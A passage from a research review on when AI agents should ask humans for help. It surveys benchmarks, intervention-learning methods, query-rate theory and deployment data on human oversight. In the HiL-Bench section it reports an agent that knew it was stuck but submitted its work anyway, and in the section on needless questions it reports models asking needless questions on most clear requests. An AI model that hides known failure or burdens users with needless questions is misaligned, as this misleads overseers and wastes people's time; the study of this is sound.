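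As answers come later, success falls more gradually when the missing information is an input than when it is the goal. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents can ask about inputs until about halfway through a task, partly because they can find some of the information by exploring. But the decline is more gradual mainly because even early answers about inputs help less. On MCP-Atlas, an answer 10% of the way through raises success by 0.38 for goals and 0.13 for inputs. By 30%, both have lost about three quarters of that benefit, leaving a gain of 0.03 for inputs, or roughly one pair out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about the goal keep more of their benefit than late answers about inputs. The experiment therefore gives little support for setting separate deadlines for the two kinds of question.

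### Is a late answer worse than none?

The abstract of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* makes the stronger claim that asking for any clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking. The full results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through the task. For goals, success was 0.71 with the late answer and 0.46 without one. Across the three benchmarks and all kinds of information, including context, answers at 70% or 90% led to better results than no answer in 12 cases, worse results in 6 and equal results in 4. The two largest shortfalls amount to one pair out of 5 and about two pairs out of 28.

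The SWE-Bench Pro results probably make late answers look somewhat better than they are. Some of those tasks took a single action with complete instructions, so all five messages, including those counted as late, arrived at the same point, after the first action. The "never" column also includes up to four extra pairs per row, but leaving them out would raise the 0.46 for goals to at most 0.55, even if all of them had failed.

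Small samples also make the MCP-Atlas curve less certain than it looks. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of 5 pairs out of 18, and several of the pairs are the same task attempted by different models. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action, or at most the second. We can't tell from this experiment whether an agent with a 400-step task has forty steps or only one in which to ask about the goal.

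On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so better-timed questions could do little to help. When a constraint was missing, no agent succeeded in any condition. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better when they knew the constraint from the start, so we can't conclude anything about timing from its flat curve.

Gulati and colleagues also found that the models' results on individual tasks were correlated, and took this as evidence that the best time to ask depends mostly on the task. But the correlations were highest, at 0.78 to 0.87, on TheAgentCompany, where timing made hardly any difference, so they may only show that the same tasks are hard for the different models.

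The evidence that late answers waste work is more consistent. The researchers counted the actions an agent took before the message arrived that did not appear in runs with complete instructions. Between the earliest and the latest message, these rose from 0% to 22% of actions on TheAgentCompany, from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas, and from 0.7 to 10.4 actions per task on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the true waste is lower. Still, a late answer can rescue a task and waste more work than an early one.

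### How often agents ask

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask a simulated user questions. Each of three models ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These rates partly reflect the prompt, which included a warning that the task might lack critical information and an instruction to ask for it. They also depend on the set-up. In Pu and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash used the asking tool in 32% of runs. The paper concludes that no model asks at the best time, but it bases that time mainly on the MCP-Atlas curves. On TheAgentCompany itself, an early answer about the goal was no better than a late one.

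Asking more questions doesn't necessarily lead to more solved tasks. When Pu and colleagues let agents ask questions on 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 32 more tasks than without asking. Over three attempts per task, Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 about 480, or about 6 and 15 questions per additional solved task. If the burden of answering a question is 5% of the value of a solved task, both models' questions are worth asking, but if it is 10%, only Sonnet's are.

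Pu and colleagues also varied what the prompt told Sonnet about the user. Without questions, the average score for partial progress was 39.3%. The last column of the table shows how much asking questions raised it.

| What the prompt told the agent about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
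| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked fewer questions when the prompt described the user's time as more valuable, even though nobody gave it a number for that value. It seems to have dropped the less useful questions first. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added 2.3. Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by the average gain per question, but the decision to ask one more depends on the gain from that extra question, which shrinks much faster than the average.

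### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may not discover that it is missing information until it is partway through a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks built around this problem. Each has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing, and it must resolve all of them to succeed. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor-racing data gives no time limit for "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions without access to it. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts may therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

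The benchmark penalises needless questions as well as missed gaps. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps it resolves. Their harmonic mean is the score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, its precision is 8%, its recall is 80% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it resolved the same four gaps with five questions, four of them relevant, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

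This score doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent resolves three of them with three questions, and another resolves all four with eight questions, half of them needless. Ask-F1 is 86% for the first agent and 67% for the second, but only the second can complete the task. If success is worth 100 points and each question subtracts 5, the second agent scores 60 and the first scores -15.

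The next table gives results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database tasks solved, full information | Solved when it must ask | Gaps resolved | Software tasks solved, full information | Solved when it must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
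| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Success drops so sharply partly because missing one gap is enough to fail the task. An agent with a 90% chance of resolving each gap would still miss at least one in about a third of tasks with four gaps. Agents also didn't always ask a question when they noticed a problem. In 45% of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

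Newer models do much better. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents that had to ask still solved at most around 30% of tasks. By October, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. These scores count solved tasks, so they don't show how many needless questions the models asked. Some of the improvement could also come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

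According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's prompt also tells agents that a knowledgeable person can answer questions, and when to ask. In DiscoBench, a web research test from Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University, agents can search, ask or answer at each checkpoint. When agents got no hint that the request might be ambiguous, the best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43% of tasks correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40%. Searching repeatedly often did worse than guessing, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*.

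### Choosing the facts that matter

In HiL-Bench tasks, every missing piece of information is essential, so an agent can solve them by asking about everything it can't find. In ordinary work, many unknown details make no difference. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter, using 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An optimisation program works out which missing facts would change the best plan, and each task also includes similarly worded facts that wouldn't.

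The four frontier models in the study uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so they chose their questions only slightly better than at random. Under the value-of-information rule, asking about facts that don't matter is worth nothing. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

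Zhou also collected 79 sessions with 19 real people. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. If the controller left out the answer about the quarter that often, the question would be worth about 17 instead of 30. The agent might then have to ask again, and each further reply would delay the report unless the agent could do other work while it waited. The experiments on MCP-Atlas, SWE-Bench Pro, TheAgentCompany and HiL-Bench used scripted messages or simulated users that supplied the missing fact at once, so their gains from asking are probably higher than the gains from asking a busy controller.

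## Learning when to call for help

The value-of-information rule requires the probability of each possible answer, and comparing acting with deferring requires the value of every later state. An agent at step 12 of the quarterly report has neither, so in practice it relies on a *signal*, a number it can compute at every step and that tends to be high when help would be useful.

### Signals and thresholds

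An agent can use its uncertainty about its next action as a signal for when to call for help. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to booking a restaurant bill under travel, 40% to entertainment and 5% to office supplies. We can measure its uncertainty by the highest probability, which is 0.55, or by the margin between the top two, which is 0.15. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, combines all three probabilities into one number. It is 0.85 here, and would be 0.11 if the model were 98% sure of one account and split the rest evenly.

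A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. A model trained on domestic invoices may be 98% sure of the wrong account for its first foreign invoice. A *novelty* signal measures how far the current state is from the states in the training data. It would flag the foreign invoice, but it might also flag a domestic invoice with an unusual layout.

The third signal is the predicted chance that the whole task will succeed. A separate model learns to predict this from the states the agent passed through in past runs and how each run ended.

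The agent asks for help whenever its signal crosses a threshold, so the threshold determines the *query rate*, the share of steps at which it asks. Suppose a company sets the threshold at the entropy level that 10% of 10,000 past steps exceeded. On similar work, the agent will ask about four questions in a forty-step report. If the company then buys a foreign subsidiary and half of the report's steps exceed the threshold, the agent will ask twenty questions.

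A signal that covers one step at a time can miss a failure of the whole task. An agent that is 99% sure of each of forty steps never drops below a threshold of 95%, but it has about a one in three chance of making at least one error. It might also pick the wrong ledger and then copy every figure from it correctly and with full confidence. A prediction of the chance that the whole task will succeed can detect both problems. But a low prediction only shows that the task is going badly, and help at that step may not improve it.

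Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues combined two of these signals in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for robots that learn from a human supervisor. The robot calls the supervisor if its estimated chance of completing the task is low or if the state is novel, which it judges by how much several versions of its policy disagree. The supervisor sets a target for how often the robot may call, and the method sets the threshold for each signal to flag that share of the states the robot has visited. The two signals may flag different states, so if each flags 5%, the robot calls in 5% to 10% of states.

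In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. The robots performed 80% better, and the people did 58% better at their own task, than with the next best method.

### An agent that has never met its expert

ThriftyDAgger learns with the supervisor present. An agent may instead learn its training tasks alone, then encounter harder tasks and an expert only after deployment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this situation, YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At each step, a coordination policy gives control to either the agent (the "novice") or the expert. The policy can observe the novice's internal state but not the expert's.

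The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows instructions, such as to stack coloured blocks. The test versions differ from the training versions, for example by having larger mazes or new colours. All the experts are programs. Each step under expert control incurs a penalty, set as a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. A policy's score combines its results over a range of penalties, up to the point where leaving everything to the expert earns about zero.

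Choosing a threshold is difficult because neither the expert nor the test tasks are available in training. Danesh and colleagues solve this by simulating the test during training. They train a weaker novice on only a few of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest. The weak novice then attempts the full set of training tasks, with the real novice standing in for the expert. They try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the weak novice's scores and keep the one that works best.

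The study compared 23 methods. Three were fixed rules: always use the novice, always use the expert, or toss a coin at every step. Thirteen used the rehearsal to tune a setting, of which one called the expert at random with a tuned probability, five measured uncertainty about the action, and seven measured novelty with Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to enclose familiar inputs in a small sphere. The remaining seven methods learned by trial and error on the test tasks with the expert present. They show roughly how well a policy could do, but they are not a fair solution to the problem.

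No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Calling the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and uncertainty signals clearly outperformed the novelty signal in 10.

Tuned methods came first in 14 environments, which Danesh and colleagues count as a success for the rehearsal. But thirteen tuned methods were competing with three fixed rules, so a tuned method would have won about 15 times if the winners had been chosen at random. The researchers also excluded environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak novice, and the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those.

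A second comparison is stronger evidence for the rehearsal. When the researchers chose thresholds by their true test performance, scores barely improved in most environments. When they replaced the policy with one learned on the test tasks, scores rose substantially in 10 of the 19. A threshold on a single number may be too simple a rule, as they conclude, but the learned policies had also practised with the real expert on the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a richer rule and how much from better information.

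In 15 environments, the learned policies did better when they could see the environment directly than when they saw only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that the signals themselves are poor. A novice that has learned only to act alone may have little usable information about when it needs help.

### Requesting a limited number of interventions

The simplest way to limit a language-model agent's questions is to state the limit in the prompt. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a prompt that sets a number of optional questions and includes a warning that the user will not answer any more. Identity checks and confirmations required by company policy don't count toward the limit. The limit is certain to hold, but the model still has to judge which questions are worth asking.

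*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate *helper* model to decide when to call for help. The agent does simulated household tasks described in text, such as finding an object that a person may have moved. A small language model with 3 billion parameters chooses the agent's actions, but at any step the helper can have a better-trained model of the same size choose one action instead.

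They first trained a model to predict the chance of success from each state. It was good at identifying which tasks would fail, so the agent could use it to stop early. It was much less useful for deciding when to get help. Each intervention raised the predicted chance of success above the threshold, so the small model took over again, soon ran into trouble, and triggered another intervention. Some runs went back and forth without getting any closer to the goal.

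The alternative is to plan ahead. Min and colleagues recorded what happened after each kind of action, with and without help, in runs where interventions came at random. From these records they calculated the policy that maximises

chance of success − r × expected number of interventions

where r is the price of an intervention. They then adjusted r until the expected number matched the budget. This takes only minutes of computation, since every new price reuses the same records. Finally, they trained the helper to imitate the calculated policy, so that it could handle states that the records don't contain.

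Suppose asking now raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% and avoids an average of 0.6 later interventions. The expected number of interventions then rises by only 0.4. With a penalty of r = 0.2 per intervention, the added penalty is 0.08, which is less than the 0.10 gain in success, so the agent should ask. If the agent counted the full 0.2 for the present intervention and ignored the later ones it avoids, it would wrongly decide not to ask.

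| When help comes | Ambiguous tasks: solved | Interventions per task | Simple tasks: solved | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60% | 4.6 |
| At random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| At random, 30% of steps | 50% | 2.9 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Threshold on predicted success, 10% | 42.5% | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.6 |
| Threshold on predicted success, 30% | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
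| Trained helper, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Trained helper, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Trained helper, low price | 60% | 2.2 | 65% | 2.9 |

On the ambiguous tasks, one well-timed intervention helped almost as much as help at every step, while the threshold did no better than random timing. But each test set had only 40 tasks. The gap between 62.5% for the helper and 47.5% for random timing is six tasks, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

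The helper also exceeded its intervention budget in five of the six settings, and in one it used twice as many interventions as planned (2.2 instead of 1.1). The plan had matched the budget only on average across the training tasks.

A bigger obstacle to using this method with people is the number of interventions needed to collect the records. Min and colleagues ran each of 1,000 training tasks 21 times, with help on anywhere from none to all of the steps. With roughly ten steps per run and help on half of them on average, that comes to about 100,000 interventions, which is too many for an accountant to provide, though a stronger model can.

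### Learning from takeovers that come late

Companies already have some records of human help, because people step in when they see an agent go wrong. In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, the supervisor takes control whenever they think it necessary, and the agent learns to imitate what they do. But if a driver grabs the wheel just before the car would hit a tree, the car learns to swerve around trees but not to stay on the road.

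In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of such delays on a simulated humanoid robot. They trained it with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections, in which a simulated expert intervened early, moderately late or very late. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with early corrections, 3,714 with moderately late ones and 3,343 with very late ones.

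An earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats actions just before a takeover as bad and all others as good. This works if the supervisor reacts at once. If the supervisor reacts much later, the method may count the original mistake as good because it happened too early, and count harmless actions just before the takeover as bad.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (the agent has made a minor mistake) to 4 (it has crashed, or a crash is unavoidable). They assume that a supervisor steps in once the accumulated errors exceed their current tolerance. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover at level 3 must then be worse than an uneventful stretch under a supervisor whose tolerance was 3 or less. An uneventful stretch isn't necessarily better if its supervisor was more tolerant, because a distracted supervisor could allow worse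 driving than the driving that made an attentive one step in early.

From many such pairs, the method learns a penalty for each action in each situation. The agent then learns to imitate the supervisor where they had control, and to keep the penalty low everywhere else. In tests with human supervisors, the agent drove a simulated car on a busy highway, through a roundabout and across an intersection. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

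| Method | Highway: distance | Ended early | Roundabout: completed | Ended early | Intersection: completed | Ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| New method | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

The improvement on the highway is large, but it took more than 2,200 interventions. At the intersection, the differences are within the margin of error. The new method also used extra runs without a supervisor, counting every crash in them as level 4. Without those runs, 50% of highway drives ended early, still far fewer than with HG-DAgger. The supervisor's ratings mattered too. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the target delay they had given the supervisor, 58% of drives ended early.

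An accountant who corrects the quarterly report at step 30 could give a similar rating in a few seconds by noting whether the error was new or had been there for a long time. Zhu and colleagues use the learned cost only to improve how the agent acts, but an agent could also call for help when the learned cost of every available action is high.

### Learning from questions that weren't needed

Supervisors also have to step in when an agent asks something it could have worked out. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses these interventions to study what happens inside a language model when it asks a needless question.

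In the experiment, the model sees a one-line request and a workspace with three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request comes in two versions with identical wording, one where only one item fits the description and one where several do. A fixed rule stands in for the overseer and marks each question about a clear request as an error. On a sample of 60 cases, the rule's labels almost always matched those of an independent human annotator (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

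The method requires a model that sometimes asks needless questions and sometimes acts directly, and only five of the 13 model families did both. Four of them asked needless questions on about 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36%.

The researchers trained two simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a request. One predicts whether the model is about to ask a question, and the other whether the request is ambiguous. In the four models that asked most often, the second probe classified requests as clear almost as consistently before needless questions as before direct actions. So these models asked even though they had the information they needed. Making them better at recognising ambiguity would probably not help, and a threshold on their uncertainty could prevent needless questions only if it were enforced.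 Phi-4, by contrast, asked needless questions mostly when its internal state was closer to "ambiguous".

Shifting the model's internal state along the direction that the first probe had learned turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions. The researchers then applied this shift only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other an imminent question. In three runs of 200 requests each on Qwen2.5-3B, this reduced errors from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model asked only two to four fewer of about 93 justified questions. Adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions increased interventions by the overseer, which watched only some of the requests, from 67, 65 and 72 to 80, 66 and 82.

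Changing a model's internal state while it runs requires access that most companies don't have. The more common approach is to train the model on the overseer's corrections. On the four models other than Qwen, this training met all the preset criteria in nine of ten runs. But Qwen also stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 justified questions in each of its three runs. Retraining only the layers that control the decision fixed this for Qwen, but it made Gemma stop asking altogether, even when several items fitted the request. A company that trains an agent to ask less should also test it on requests where it needs to ask.

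Models can sometimes stop asking needless questions without training. In an earlier version of the experiment, three models repeated a question the user had just answered, in 45–67% of cases. The software wasn't showing them their previous question. Once it did, both models that the researchers retested stopped repeating questions.

These models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and their task was far simpler than a quarterly report. The corrections also came from a rule with access to the right answer, whereas a log of human interventions would contain mistakes and omissions.

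### Must an agent keep asking forever?

An agent that learns from every answer should need to ask less often over time. UCRL2-MC learned which drivers to rely on by giving control to unproven ones, which is acceptable when the car is reset after each crash. If a mistake is irreversible, the agent can't learn by making it and has to ask someone who already knows what to do.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether such an agent can ever become self-sufficient. At each of T steps, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The chance of getting through the whole task is the product of these probabilities. *Regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's:

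R = μ₁(mentor) × … × μ_T(mentor) − μ₁(agent) × … × μ_T(agent)

where μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t. As with ordinary errors, even a small risk at every step adds up over a long task.

The agent also needs a reason to think an answer applies to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If two invoices are almost the same, the right treatment for one is almost as safe for the other.

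Even with this assumption, no agent can safely reduce its query rate to zero in every environment. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average.

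If an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain without an answer, and in those it can only guess. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 0.001%, whereas the mentor would have been safe throughout.

This agent could have protected itself by asking once in every section, at only 1% of steps. But if an agent's query rate falls to zero as tasks get longer, some environments will have too many sections for it to ask in each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

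### When the query rate can fall to zero

That proof relies on a mentor whose decisions grow more complex without limit as the task gets longer, but real experts usually follow some pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that regret and query rate can both approach zero if local generalization holds and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex.

They measure complexity in two ways. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. If each policy in the class approves everything below some cutoff and rejects everything above it, the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if new situations are reasonably spread out rather than concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose the situations, the proof needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that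 even the class of cutoff policies fails to meet on a continuous scale.

To achieve this, the algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It compares the policies by querying the mentor at occasional random times. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

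In a task of a million steps where one number describes each situation, the algorithm asks questions at random on 10% of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%. The ignored factors are large for a task this long, so the example only illustrates how the two parts work together.

The need for help also declines very slowly. For situations described by n numbers, the guaranteed query rate shrinks roughly in proportion to

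T^(−1/(4n+2))

For the rate to halve, the task has to be 64 times as long with n = 1 and about four trillion times as long with n = 10. These figures come from upper bounds, so a real agent might need far less help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor is unlikely to get through the task.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) achieves much faster progress by making stronger assumptions. Its system sorts a stream of cases into N categories. For each case it can guess or ask an expert, and it never finds out whether a guess was right. The paper assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that each category occupies a convex region, so any point between two members of a category also belongs to it.

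Suppose an accountant assigns purchases to one of two accounts according to whether their price is above or below a cutoff. If purchases of 120 and 300 both went to office supplies, the system can infer that one of 200 belongs there too. It asks the accountant only when a price doesn't lie between two prices known to belong to the same account, so it never makes a mistake. For N accounts and T purchases, the expected number of questions is at most 2N ln(T + 1). With two accounts, this limit is about 28 questions for the first 1,000 purchases and 55 for the first million.

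This system never guesses wrong, so its guarantee would hold even if a single error were catastrophic. Possible irreversible errors alone therefore don't force an agent to keep asking the expert. It has to keep asking if the expert's decisions have no pattern that a limited number of answers can reveal.

The order of cases can also matter. If an adversary always sends a purchase near the unknown boundary between the two accounts, each answer halves the uncertain range, but the next case falls within the remaining range. Réveillard and colleagues show that the total cost then grows in proportion to T for any method, because the system must either keep asking or keep risking errors. Plaut and colleagues use a model in which a mistake close to the boundary does little harm, and they found that at least some problems of this kind remain solvable.

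Convex regions are much harder to learn when each case is described by more numbers. With d numbers per case, the bound grows like (ln T)^d, and the system only starts asking the expert less often once the number of cases is exponential in d. The language models that Réveillard and colleagues used represent each question with 784 to 4,096 numbers, so the cautious system would ask the expert almost every time. They therefore added a setting that lets the system guess when a case is much closer to one known region than to any other.

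They tested this version on questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups whose questions could share an answer. A correct guess earned 1 point, asking the expert subtracted 1, and a wrong guess subtracted 10, so guessing is better than asking when the system is more than 82% likely to be right. When each method used its best setting, this version lost fewer points than three alternatives, and its lead over the closest one grew over time. However, it no longer has a guarantee against errors, and someone has to choose its setting before knowing which will work best.

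Neither model describes the quarterly report well. The agent's choice of ledger determines what it sees next, so its cases are not independent draws. Plaut and colleagues let situations depend on earlier actions, but they compare the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations, so they don't count the harm the agent does by getting into worse ones. They posed the full problem, a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no second attempt, as an open question.

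Both guarantees also assume that the expert's policy never changes. If the company moves the price boundary between its two accounts, the system that sorts purchases by price will keep applying the old rule inside its known ranges without ever asking about them again. Occasional random questions would reveal the change. If the system asked about a random 1% of the purchases it was sure about, it would put about 100 affected purchases, on average, into the wrong account before it learned of the new rule.

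## How much autonomy deployed agents get, and how well humans step in

Companies that sell agents can record how long an agent works, when it stops to ask a question and when a user interrupts it. The largest collections of this data come from Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly concern software development.

### How long agents work before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, into *turns*. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

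Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they get in practice. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but concedes that this time isn't directly comparable to the length of an agent's turn. Agents work much faster than people, so a 45-minute turn could contain several hours of human work.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every action. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have quit before their 750th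 session.

On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and needed a password or other access in 12%, so many stops had little to do with uncertainty about the request. Users' reasons for interrupting also varied, so the interruption rate is not an error rate. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

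Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But if every step had that chance, 27% of forty-step tasks and 55% of hundred-step tasks would contain at least one irreversible step. These two estimates assume that irreversible actions are spread evenly across tasks, when in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

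*Research acceleration* reports on longer tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes.

This figure doesn't show whether the interventions helped. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 22 of them with an intervention. If people also step in on 50 of the 60 failures, the success rate is 31% with an intervention and 64% without. If they step in on only 10 of the failures, it is 69% with and 26% without. Even these rates wouldn't measure the benefit of intervening, because people tend to intervene when a task is already going badly.

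### What a low intervention rate means

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Suppose every intervention corrects an error, and in August the agent made six errors per session, of which users corrected 90%. The drop to 3.3 could mean that the agent now makes 3.7 errors and users still correct 90%. It could also mean that the agent still makes six and users correct only 55%, because they trust it too much to check. Or the agent may be no better but working on easier tasks.

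Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which supports the explanation that the agent improved. But Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether the agent succeeded, and the average number of interventions also covers easier sessions.

A company can test these explanations. To rule out easier tasks, it can give the old and new agents the same work. To detect misplaced trust, it can have someone carefully inspect a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened. If 20 of 200 such runs contain a serious error, users are missing serious errors in about 10% of the runs they leave alone.

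### More work than people can review

The number of agents a person runs at once also affects how closely they can follow each one. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They counted the most agents each user had working at the same time during one week in June 2026, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's employees. Among all OpenAI employees in the study, 29% ran five or more at once.

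The median OpenAI employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours. For an agent that errs every ten hours, the review interval calculated earlier was 55 minutes. If someone spent five minutes on each review, checking 71 hours of work would take about six and a half hours, leaving little time for anything else. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusual workplace, since its staff know the tools well and have no usage limits.

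*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of merged *pull requests*, proposed changes to a shared codebase that colleagues can review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

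The number of pull requests per developer reached about twice its early-2025 level after ten months, and the company's total volume rose to 3.1 times that level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half received approval without comment throughout. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened:

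| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers covered many of those, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

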